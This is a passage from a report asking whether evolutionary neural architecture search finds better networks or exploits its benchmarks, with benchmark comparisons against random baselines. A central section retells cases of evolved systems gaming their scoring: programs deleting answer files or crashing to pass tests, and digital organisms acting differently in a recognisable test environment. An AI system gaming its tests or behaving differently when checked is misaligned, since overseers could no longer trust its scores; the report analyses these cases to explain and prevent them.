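# Does evolutionary architecture search exploit its benchmarks or find better networks?

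## How evolution searches for network architectures, and what its score measures

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's structure, meaning which operations the network applies, in what order, and which outputs feed into which later steps. One of the oldest methods is evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate architectures, copies the better-scoring ones with random changes, and discards others. In their survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), Elsken, Metzen and Hutter trace the first evolutionary design of neural networks they know of to 1989.

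For almost three decades after that, hand-designed networks remained more accurate than evolved ones. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, reported the first evolved image classifier to beat them. The largest version of this classifier, AmoebaNet, set a record on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. The search, however, had scored each candidate only on its accuracy on 5,000 small pictures from another dataset. Evolutionary algorithms have a reputation for raising their score in ways nobody wanted, which raises the question of how well such a score measures a network's quality.

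### Fitness, weights and data

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes evolution as a process that can happen wherever replication, variation and selection occur together, whether or not biology is involved. A programmer can supply all three. Copying a data structure is replication, and changing a random element of the copy, a mutation, is variation. For selection, the experimenter writes a fitness function, an automatic score that determines which candidates reproduce. To evolve a stable gait for a legged robot, for example, one might measure how far the robot walks before it falls and breed from the controllers that got farthest. Distance is a stand-in for a stable gait, but the algorithm selects on distance alone. Many of the paper's anecdotes come from this kind of gap between the score and the goal.

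In architecture search, the candidates are network designs, and each must be trained before its accuracy can be measured. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to fit a set of labelled examples. Many early systems evolved structure and weights together. Gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, does better than evolution at setting millions of weights for tasks with labelled data. More recent systems therefore use gradient descent for the weights and evolve only the structure, as Elsken and colleagues explain.

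White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the resulting problem as one minimisation inside another. The inner problem, training, is to find the weights ŵ(a) that give each architecture a the lowest loss, a measure of error, on the training data. The outer problem, the search, is to find the architecture whose trained weights give the lowest loss on separate data, the validation set. The dataset, training procedure and computing budget are fixed, so a perfect solution would be the best architecture for that dataset under that procedure, but not necessarily for another dataset or procedure.

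Most work on AmoebaNet and its relatives uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, the forerunner of AmoebaNet, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) trained weights on 45,000 of these pictures. Another 5,000 formed the validation set that supplied the fitness score, so one percentage point of fitness was fifty pictures. The team kept the remaining 10,000 as a test set for the final report. Neither the evolutionary algorithm nor the training had access to the test pictures, and the team also chose its best experiment by validation accuracy.

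A fitness value also depends on much besides the architecture. Elsken and colleagues point out that a better learning-rate schedule or better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) raises CIFAR-10 accuracy substantially, and that these choices may affect published results more than the searched architectures do. This matters a good deal when comparing papers, but less within one search, where every candidate gets the same treatment. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) concludes more generally that which architecture appears best depends on the evaluation conditions as well as the topology.

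### The NASNet cell space

An evolutionary search can propose only architectures in its search space. AmoebaNet's space came from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). They built it for a reinforcement learning search and named it after the network they found, NASNet. They had noticed that good hand-made image networks repeat a few motifs many times, so they searched for the motif and fixed the rest of the network.

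The algorithm designs two small graphs of operations, called cells. The normal cell preserves the height and width of the image representation, and the reduction cell halves them. People choose how the cells stack, how many times the normal cell repeats in each stage (N), and how many filters, or feature channels, the first convolutions have (F). All copies of a cell have the same structure but separate weights.

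In the version that Real and colleagues used, a cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and builds five intermediate results in sequence. Each step takes two existing results, applies an operation to each, and adds the outputs. Any results that no later step uses go into the cell's output. The eight permitted operations are standard in image networks: convolutions of several shapes, average and max pooling, and passing a result on unchanged. Each step therefore requires choosing two inputs and two operations, so with five steps in each of two cell designs, forty choices specify an architecture completely.

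Forty choices still allow a very large number of designs. Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Neural Architecture Search*, counted the possibilities for one cell of this kind. The first step has two available inputs and eight operations for each half of the pair, which gives 2² × 8² = 256 options. The second step has three available inputs, and so on up to six for the fifth. Multiplying the options for the five steps gives 5.6 × 10¹⁴ cells, of which about 10¹² are distinct. AmoebaNet has two cells, chosen independently, so its whole space is the square of that number, about 3 × 10²⁹, or about 10²⁴ without duplicates. *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists the size of AmoebaNet's space as 5.6 × 10¹⁴, which counts only one cell. For the original NASNet space, which had thirteen operations and two ways of combining them, White and colleagues give 10³⁵.

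A search that trains 20,000 networks covers almost none of this space. In another sense the space is narrow, because every network in it is a stack of convolutions and poolings arranged in a layout that people designed with successful earlier image networks in mind. Elsken and colleagues argue that such knowledge makes it easy to define a space that suits the task, but also makes a large advance over existing networks unlikely, since nothing in the space can differ from them fundamentally.

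### Ageing evolution, step by step

Real and colleagues call their algorithm aging evolution, or regularized evolution. Its three settings are the population size P, the sample size S and the total number of models C.

1. Fill the population with P random architectures. Train each one and record its validation accuracy.
2. Draw S models at random from the population, with replacement.
3. Take the most accurate model in the sample as the parent. Copy its architecture and apply one mutation to the copy, the child.
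4. Train the child, measure its validation accuracy and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest model in the population, however accurate it is.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the count of trained models reaches C. Then return the most accurate model in the whole history, including those long since removed.

Most children are produced by one of two mutations. The op mutation picks one of the twenty operations in the design and replaces it with a random one from the list. The hidden state mutation picks one of the twenty inputs and connects it to a different intermediate result in the same cell, as long as this creates no loop. In 5% of cases, the child is an unchanged copy of its parent and is trained again. No mutation uses any knowledge of what makes a network good. Only the choice of parent in step 3 directs the search, and the paper describes the method as "random search plus selection".

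For AmoebaNet, P was 100 and S was 25, the best of five pairs the team tried. Candidates were small (N = 3, F = 24), and each trained on a single GPU for 25 epochs, or passes through the training data. The team then scored each candidate on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images held back from training. One run of the experiment evaluated about 20,000 models on 450 GPUs in roughly seven days, or a little under four GPU-hours per model, and the team did five runs.

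The sample size S determines how strongly the algorithm favors accurate models. With S = 1, it picks the parent at random, regardless of accuracy. With S = 25 and P = 100, the top model has a 22% chance of being sampled and becoming the parent in each cycle (1 − 0.99²⁵). The parent comes from the top ten models 93% of the time and almost never from the bottom half. A model lives for 100 cycles, so if cycles ran one at a time, a model that stayed on top throughout would have about 22 children. Selection depends only on rank, so when two models have nearly equal accuracy, one or two validation images can determine which becomes the parent.

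That is why step 5, the algorithm's new element, matters. The 2017 forerunner drew two models at a time, bred from the better and removed the worse. Under such a rule, a model that trained well by luck can stay in the population for the whole experiment and fill it with offspring. Ageing soon removes every model, so a design persists only if its copies keep scoring well when they are trained from scratch. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, with some supporting evidence. In small experiments on five combinations of dataset and search space, ageing beat the standard method in four; the exception involved extremely short runs. They also built a toy problem without neural networks, in which candidates were strings of zeros and ones and the score was the fraction of zeros plus random noise of the size they had observed in network training. The two methods did about equally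 well on short strings, and ageing pulled ahead as the strings grew longer.

Ageing does not, however, remove the advantage of a design that happens to suit the 5,000 validation pictures, because retrained copies face the same pictures every time. Step 6 also favours lucky runs, because it takes the highest score in the entire history. Real and colleagues took the 20 best models of each experiment, enlarged them (N = 6, F = 32) and trained them for 600 epochs, rather than relying on that single score. AmoebaNet-A is the evolved architecture with the highest validation accuracy. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 3.34% ± 0.06, against 3.41% for a NASNet of about the same size, a difference of seven pictures in 10,000.

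The search may have selected for training speed as well as accuracy. Because the machines worked independently, a network that trained quickly entered the population sooner and could reproduce sooner. Real and colleagues speculate that this is why their evolved networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning, but they did not test the idea. If they are right, the search rewarded a desirable property that was not part of the fitness function.

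Regularized evolution is still in use. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a large language model writes a new search space for each task, which the algorithm then searches by default with a population of 16.

### How score and capability can part

Here, a gain in score counts as an exploit if it would vanish under another evaluation that the experimenter would accept as equally valid. The better-known term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their definition depends on what the designer intended, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell an undesirable surprise from a brilliant one. The definition used here requires only scoring the same candidate again in another acceptable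 way and checking whether the gain remains. It also covers cases that nobody would call gaming, such as luck. Gains can fail this test for five different reasons, and each takes a different observation to expose.

The most notorious problem is an evaluator fault, a bug or loophole in the scoring code, simulator or test that lets a candidate score well without doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Such a score is perfectly reproducible in the original evaluator but falls sharply in an independently written one. The NASNet search space leaves little room for exploiting such faults, because a candidate consists of forty choices among standard operations, and no combination of them can read the labels or alter the scoring code.

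Selection inflation is the amount by which the best observed score among many candidates exceeds that candidate's true accuracy. It can occur even when no candidate exploits a loophole in the benchmark. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats it as the most basic form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper's model, the score M equals the goal G plus random noise. Selecting the candidates with the highest M favors both high G and high noise, so their G predictably falls short of M. This happens with any inexact measure. Researchers can detect the inflation by retraining the winner several times from new random weights and scoring it on pictures that played no part in the search. If luck helped it win, the average will be lower than the winning score.

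The harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M, so the highest scorers tend to be worse than those just below them. Luck on a validation set seems closer to the normal case, because it adds up many small accidents. It will more often put a decent candidate in first place with an inflated score than a worthless one. An evaluator fault seems closer to the power-law case, since most candidates get an accurate score and a rare few get an enormous bonus, which can put a worthless candidate first.

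Proxy evaluation also introduces bias. It replaces full training with something that takes less compute, such as fewer epochs, a smaller network, weights shared between candidates, or a predicted score. The AmoebaNet search ranked small networks after 25 epochs in order to find large ones that would train for 600. Elsken and colleagues note that such shortcuts typically underestimate final performance, which does no harm as long as the ranking stays the same. They also cite evidence that the ranking can change dramatically when the shortcut differs too much from the full evaluation. Repeating the search doesn't remove this error, because an architecture that learns fast and then stalls will rank high after 25 epochs with any random seed. The remedy is to train a sample of candidates in full, including some that the proxy ranked low, and compare the two rankings.

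Test-set reuse can happen across papers. A research team may avoid using the test set in its search but still start from architectures that earlier teams published because their test accuracy was high. Over the years, the test set then influences choices much as a validation set does. Sometimes the influence is more direct, as when Real and colleagues picked one variant, AmoebaNet-C, by its CIFAR-10 test accuracy while their experiments were still running. They explain that they meant to benchmark it only on ImageNet. This choice is defensible for a claim about ImageNet, but it makes the variant's CIFAR-10 test accuracy unreliable as evidence. Researchers can check whether reuse has distorted results by collecting new test images with the original procedure and seeing whether the accuracy gaps between older and newer networks remain.

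An architecture might pass all of these checks and still lead only because it suits one dataset. A transfer test checks for this by retraining the architecture's weights on different data and comparing the result with rivals retrained the same way. Rankings can reverse sharply, even for networks that no algorithm searched for. Jeong and colleagues tabulate single-run results for six methods, including WideResNet-16-4, a fixed network designed by hand. On NinaPro, a set of muscle signals from hand gestures, its error is 6.78%, the second best of the six. On Spherical, a set of pictures projected onto a sphere, its error is 85.77%, the worst. The scoring is sound in both cases, but the network suits only the first problem.

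Whether fitting an architecture to one dataset counts as an exploit depends on the claim being made. A gain on CIFAR-10 is real for someone who needs a CIFAR-10 classifier, because they have no reason to accept another dataset as an equally valid test. But anyone who claims to have found a better image network in general has to accept other image datasets as equally valid, and a gain that disappears on them is an exploit in the sense defined above.

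Whether evolution exploits its benchmarks or finds better networks therefore depends on how much of an evolved architecture's lead over a random baseline remains under other evaluations. The baseline is the accuracy of architectures drawn at random from the same search space and trained in the same way. The lead can be measured again with a different evaluator, with new seeds and new validation images, after full training, on a fresh test set, and on other datasets, and the results can differ from one check to the next. An architecture may keep its lead in every check that uses CIFAR-10 and lose it on all other datasets. It is then the best on its benchmark and ordinary on other data, even though nothing was hacked.

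## What evolved programs and creatures exploited in their fitness functions

Much of evolutionary algorithms' reputation for exploiting a score comes from one collection of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues released the first version in 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020. The organisers asked for anecdotes on digital-evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked a "greatest hits" selection. The later version has 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the accounts come largely from people who ran the experiments.

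Of the 27 stories with their own headings, 11 are about exploits, in which the fitness function missed the goal or candidates benefited from bugs. The others describe unexpected but valid solutions, or resemblances to biology. In one of these, a simulated six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground. Its designers thought this was impossible, but the search produced a robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows.

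The collection is good evidence that exploits are easy to find, since random changes plus selection turned up flaws that people had missed in their own simulators and tests. It is poor evidence of how often this happens, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong. Ninety submissions could come from a few hundred experiments or from a hundred thousand. The organisers also chose the most striking stories. On the other hand, many exploits never reach print, because, as Lehman and colleagues note, papers usually report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. They leave the measurement of prevalence to future work, perhaps a survey of practitioners, yet they conclude that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception". The anecdotes can't settle whether it is, and are more useful for showing how exploits work.

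### Shortcuts that the goal left open

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. In one experiment, fitness was a creature's average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snakelike movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. The simulator measured their speed correctly, but a longer trial would have been just as acceptable to Sims, and a creature lying on the ground would have done badly in it. Sims repaired the experiment by letting each creature settle before the measurement began, so that standing tall no longer stored useful energy. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still includes a video of outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

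Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures for jumping and also had to change his fitness function. The first version measured the highest point that a creature's centre of gravity reached. It mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times higher. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, so a longer pole meant a higher score. Lehman and colleagues do not report another change to the fitness function.

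Fixing a fitness function often closes only the shortcut that someone noticed, and the search then finds another. William Punch worked with a group of physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and one result put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this. The next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

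### Programs that could reach their tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs. A candidate repair's fitness is the number of user-supplied tests it passes. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, describes an early trial on a web server with a security hole in POST, the function through which visitors send data to the server. Five tests covered other functions and one checked for the security hole, so GenProg could pass them all by removing POST, which it did. After the team added a test that required POST to work, GenProg produced a good repair.

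Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a similar experience with a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. Both programs left their tests intact and exploited the fact that tests describe only part of what a program should do. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that one can always construct a program that satisfies such a partial description and fails elsewhere.

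Other evolved programs changed the conditions of their evaluation. In one experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many plainly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One program had deleted the answer files, and the fitness function gave full marks when the files were missing. The other programs in the population then received perfect scores whether or not they worked, without having inherited anything from the program that deleted the files.

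Weimer reports a subtler case with the programming language PHP, in which two pieces of testing software interpreted a program's exit status differently, so a program that always crashed counted as passing. In another project, the team limited the processor time programs could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

Better tests fixed most of these exploits. Lehman and colleagues report that in the GenProg cases they describe, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working programs. Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. GenProg now also checks, before the search starts, that the original program compiles, fails the tests that expose the bug and passes all the others.

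Studies of program repair give a rough measure of how common exploits are. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches that researchers had reported for GenProg and two other systems. Most of the patches did not produce correct outputs for the inputs in their own tests, because the software that evaluated them contained errors. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality. Exploits were therefore more than occasional in this field's published results, but the proportion depends on the system. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025) cites an earlier study by Smith and colleagues in which automated repair lowered performance on held-out tests. Its own experiments found an average improvement, although some patches still fit only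 the tests that had guided the repair.

A patch that deletes a function can still succeed. Le Goues and colleagues recall an experiment in which GenProg closed a security hole in PHP but disabled single-character replacement in text. They replayed 12,000 historical requests to a web server running the repaired version, and the share of responses that differed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The patch is therefore adequate if the server only has to handle its usual traffic, but not if the program must keep all its functions.

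### Errors in simulators and games

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The software had to stop the plane without overstressing the aircraft, cable or pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers.

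Feldt could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. When a braking force exceeded the largest number the program could store, the value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no damage, so the most violent landings could receive perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues explain how Feldt found the error but not how the simulator was corrected.

Approximate physics can have a similar effect without arithmetic overflow. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between two long steps, before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out. The push added energy, which the robots used to vibrate across the ground. To prevent this, the team increased the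 damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

Two further cases involved neural networks that could only choose moves in a game. One played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, in a student competition at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. It could choose squares very far away, and evolution favoured networks that did so immediately. Opposing programs ran out of memory while expanding their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, so they crashed and forfeited the match.

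The other network played the Atari game Q\*bert. A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution to set its weights, with the game score as fitness. The search found a sequence of moves that completed the first level but left the game stuck there, with the platforms blinking and the points still rising. These moves raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The bug had been in the game for decades, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it. A candidate can therefore exploit an evaluator without access to any files, if the evaluator responds to some of the candidate's ordinary outputs in an unintended way.

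### Patterns in the test

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves, and they can copy faster by performing certain computing tasks. To keep faster copying from confusing the results, Ofria had the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

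Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs and copied quickly otherwise. He then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn the same way as those in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and some of its copies would then benefit. Ofria finally replaced the separate test by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the main experiment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

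The most useful case for architecture search is one where evolution shaped neural networks. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied whether networks with separate modules are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Their simulated organisms encounter food items one at a time and must learn which to eat. Each organism's network has ten inputs. Eight indicate which item is present, four for summer items and four for winter items. The other two signal reward after eating nutritious food and punishment after eating poisonous food. A single output determines whether the organism eats the item.

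Evolution controls more in this experiment than in the AmoebaNet search. Mutations can add, remove or move connections, change their strength, or convert a neuron from one type to another. Regular neurons pass signals on, while modulatory neurons control learning elsewhere in the network. During an organism's lifetime, the weight of a connection from neuron j to neuron i changes by

Δw = η · m · aᵢ · aⱼ

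where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, η is a fixed learning rate of 0.04, and m is the modulatory signal reaching neuron i. When m is zero, the connection does not learn. To solve the task as intended, a network has to send the reward and punishment signals through modulatory neurons, so that a bad experience with one item changes its response to that item and not to the rest.

The team randomly reassigned which items were poisonous in each generation, because otherwise evolution could build the right answers into the network and organisms would not need to learn anything. But Lehman and colleagues report that an early version of the experiment always alternated food and poison. The high-scoring networks that evolved had almost no connections or internal neurons, and they ignored most of the inputs that identified the items. They reversed their most recent reward, alternating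 between eating and not eating.

A very simple network can do this if it eats by default and has one inhibitory path from the reward input to the output. After it eats a nutritious item, the reward signal makes it skip the next item, which is poisonous. Skipping produces no signal, so the network eats the item after that, which is nutritious again. If the sequence begins with poison, the network makes one mistake and is correct from then on. It can get an almost perfect score without learning which items are poisonous.

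Testing the networks in new lifetimes from the same early version would not have exposed the trick. Each new lifetime would have reassigned the poison but kept the alternation, so the trick would still have worked. It came to light because the networks looked too simple for the task. Held-out tests on image datasets have the same limitation. If a misleading pattern runs through a whole collection of pictures, it will be in both the validation set and the test set, and a good score on held-out pictures will not reveal it.

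Putting the items in random order solved the problem. In the published experiment, a lifetime has three years, each with a summer and a winter of five days. Each day presents the season's four items, two of them nutritious, in random order. Counting the six possible daily orders of food and poison shows that the old trick would now be right about 54% of the time, against 50% for eating everything, because within a day a nutritious item is still more likely to be followed by a poisonous one than by the other nutritious one.

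Ellefsen and colleagues also varied the lifetimes, giving each generation four new random ones that all its networks faced. They then tested the best network from each run in 80 random lifetimes. They count 25,920 possible lifetimes, but they get this by multiplying the 24 possible daily orders by the number of days. If each day's order is independent, 30 days allow 24³⁰ orders (about 2.5 × 10⁴¹), too many for a network to memorise, even before counting the 36 ways to assign the poison.

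After these changes, networks had to learn to score highly. The team ran each version of the experiment 100 times, with 400 networks per generation for 20,000 generations. Networks selected for performance alone reached a median score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Those also selected for having few connections reached 0.94. Without modulatory neurons, the medians fell to 0.70 and 0.72. The successful networks needed dozens of connections, with a median of 35.5 even with a penalty on connections. The shortcut had needed only a few, which helps to explain why the search found it first. If the early version already penalised connections, the penalty would have favoured the shortcut even more.

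Adrian Thompson used evolution to configure the connections on a reprogrammable chip so that it would distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a valid solution that exceeded expectations. That is fair if the circuit only had to work on that chip in that laboratory, but if it was supposed to work on any chip of the same model, the perfect score was an exploit. The circuit resembles an image network that works well only on the dataset used to select it.

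A suspicious result can also be sound. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the correct input signal. The system produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected to find a fault in the fitness calculation, but the solution passed a test of every possible case. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the software evaluated them.

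### Conditions that made the exploits possible

Three conditions account for most of these cases. First, a candidate may be able to affect its evaluator, either directly, as when a program deletes files, or through outputs that trigger a bug. Second, the evaluation may be fixed and predictable, so that responding to an irrelevant detail of the test earns a high score every time. Third, a high-scoring shortcut may be easy to reach by mutation, so that the search finds it before the intended solution.

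An exploit must be easy to reach, because evolution can only select what mutation produces. That was almost enough to produce Sims's falling creatures, since growing taller was easier than coordinating several limbs. In another experiment in the collection, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution uses small, balanced turns and requires carefully chosen connection strengths. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light, because a much larger part of the search space produces spinning. This easier solution was also a good one, because it worked at higher speeds and was less affected by differences between robots.

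Evolved programs and creatures have more ways to score well without doing the intended task when they have access to the evaluator or the test is predictable. The repairs are some evidence for this, because each changed a condition and left the rest of the experiment largely intact. Randomising the order of food and poison removed the alternation, and networks that learned took over. Randomising Ofria's test inputs made the test less predictable and the exploit less effective, but did not eliminate the exploit. However, the repairs were not controlled experiments, and the researchers often changed several things at once.

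### The same conditions in a search over cells

The comparison below applies these conditions to the search described earlier, in which evolution chooses a cell from a fixed list of operations and gradient descent trains the weights. Because the comparison relies on the structure of the search rather than on measurements, it can rule out some routes to a false score but cannot show how much the remaining ones contribute.

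| Condition | Example among evolved programs and creatures | Search over cells with trained weights | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate can alter its evaluation directly | A GenProg program deletes the correct answers | A cell is a graph of standard image operations and cannot touch files, labels or the accuracy calculation | No |
| The candidate's outputs can trigger a fault | A distant move crashes opposing programs | The network only outputs scores for ten classes, and the evaluator compares the highest with the label | Hardly |
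| The evaluation is fixed and predictable | Food and poison always alternate | Every candidate faces the same validation pictures and the same training budget | Yes |
| Mutation can reach a cheap route to a high score | A few connections suffice to reverse the last reward | A changed operation may help a cell learn faster early on or happen to suit the validation pictures | Partly |

The fixed list of operations provides the protection against direct access, so evolving free-form programs removes that protection. Even within the cell space, the list does not guarantee that the evaluator is correct. If a data preparation mistake put some validation pictures into the training set, networks that memorised better would gain an unfair advantage without doing anything unusual.

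Exploiting faults through a network's outputs is also harder when training sets the weights. In the Q\*bert experiment, evolution set the weights according to the game score, so it could favour the sequence of moves that triggered the bug. In the cell search, the validation score affects only which graphs survive, not their weights. Numerical overflow would also bring little advantage. If it made a network's outputs meaningless and faulty scoring code assigned every picture to the same class, accuracy would be about 10% on a balanced set of ten classes.

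The fixed evaluation remains the main weakness, although some ways of exploiting it are impossible. A trained image network of this kind processes each test picture separately and remembers nothing about the previous one, so it could not exploit pictures that came in a regular order. A cell also cannot store the validation answers. AmoebaNet's space has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible designs, so the choice of architecture contains at most 98 bits of information, while the labels of 5,000 pictures in ten equally common classes contain about 16,600 bits. An architecture can still score higher because it happens to suit these particular pictures.

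The training budget is equally predictable, and a short one favours designs that learn quickly, even though no candidate can detect the budget. Ofria's organisms behaved differently in the test because its inputs were recognisable, but a network cell receives no such signal to distinguish the search from final training.

The pictures themselves can also contain shortcuts. If most photographs of ships have a blue background, gradient descent may train a network to associate blue with ships. This resembles the alternation of food and poison, but it affects every architecture trained on the same pictures, including those that people design or sample at random. The search benefits only if some cells use the association better than others. More generally, an exploit in a cell search can add no more than the difference between the scores of ordinary and highly ranked architectures. Krcah's creatures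 could multiply their score almost tenfold by growing a longer pole, but a cell search cannot gain that much if most networks in its space already classify nearly all the pictures correctly.

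## How much searched architectures gain over random ones

An evolved network's accuracy depends on the search space, the recipe that trains its weights, and the search itself. Comparing the network with a random baseline from the same search space, trained with the same recipe, isolates the effect of the search. If the two are equally accurate, the search has added nothing, even if the evolved network is very good.

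Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, recommend comparing every method with two baselines. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it untested, so its expected accuracy is the average over the search space. Random search evaluates many randomly drawn architectures and returns the best, and it should get as much time as the method under test. A method that beats random sampling can distinguish better architectures from worse ones, but it must also beat random search to show that mutation, or whatever else guides it, achieves more than trying many random designs and keeping the best.

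### Eight search methods on five datasets

*NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling. It included only methods with available code and a search time under four GPU-days on CIFAR-10. Most are variants of DARTS, which trains one large network containing all the permitted operations and uses gradient descent to decide which to keep. NSGANET is the only evolutionary method.

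For each method and dataset, the team drew eight architectures at random from the method's own search space and trained them with the method's own final training code. They then ran the search eight times with different random seeds, trained the eight results in the same way and compared the mean test accuracies:

RI = 100 × (Accₘ − Accᵣ) / Accᵣ

Here Accₘ is the mean accuracy of the searched architectures, Accᵣ that of the random ones, and RI the relative improvement in percent. A well-designed search space or training recipe raises both means, so its effect is not attributed to the search method.

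Besides CIFAR-10, the datasets were CIFAR-100 (as many pictures as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes), Sport8 (1,579 photographs of eight sports), MIT67 (15,620 indoor scenes) and Flowers102 (8,189 flowers). The table gives the relative improvements that Yang and colleagues found, to which this report adds each method's average over the five datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sport8 | MIT67 | Flowers102 | Average |
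|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGANET | −0.48 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| PDARTS | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| StacNAS | 0.43 | 2.87 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.71 |
| MANAS | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| DARTS | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ENAS | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| NAO | 0.44 | −0.01 | −2.05 | −1.53 | −0.13 | −0.66 |
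| CNAS | 0.74 | −0.89 | −1.06 | −0.66 | −2.48 | −0.87 |

Searched architectures did worse than random ones in 13 of the 40 results, and the average gain across all 40 was 0.14%. Only PDARTS beat random sampling on every dataset.

NSGANET was the only method to do worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10, yet it has the highest average across the five datasets. One possible reason for the CIFAR-10 result is that NSGANET tries to reduce a network's computation as well as its error, which may lower the network's accuracy. Its searches were also small. With a population of 40 and 20 offspring in each of 30 generations, it trained about 640 candidates for 20 epochs each, whereas each AmoebaNet run tried 20,000. NSGANET's results are therefore a fair test only of small evolutionary searches.

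Each score evidently comes from a search on that same dataset, not from reusing cells found on CIFAR-10, because Yang and colleagues divided every dataset into training, validation and test parts and list separate search settings for several of them. Evolution's 2.00% gain on MIT67 therefore came from searching on MIT67. Most of the methods' hyperparameters, the settings that people choose by hand, did carry over from CIFAR-10. CNAS made the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but lost to random sampling on the other four datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning hyperparameters on CIFAR-10 may explain why results varied more on other datasets.

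Some of the smaller gains could also be due to chance. Sport8's test set has about 316 photographs, so NSGANET's 0.43% gain there amounts to at most 1.4 more photographs classified correctly per network. Its 2.00% gain on MIT67, which has about 3,100 test photographs, amounts to dozens.

### The effect of the recipe and the space

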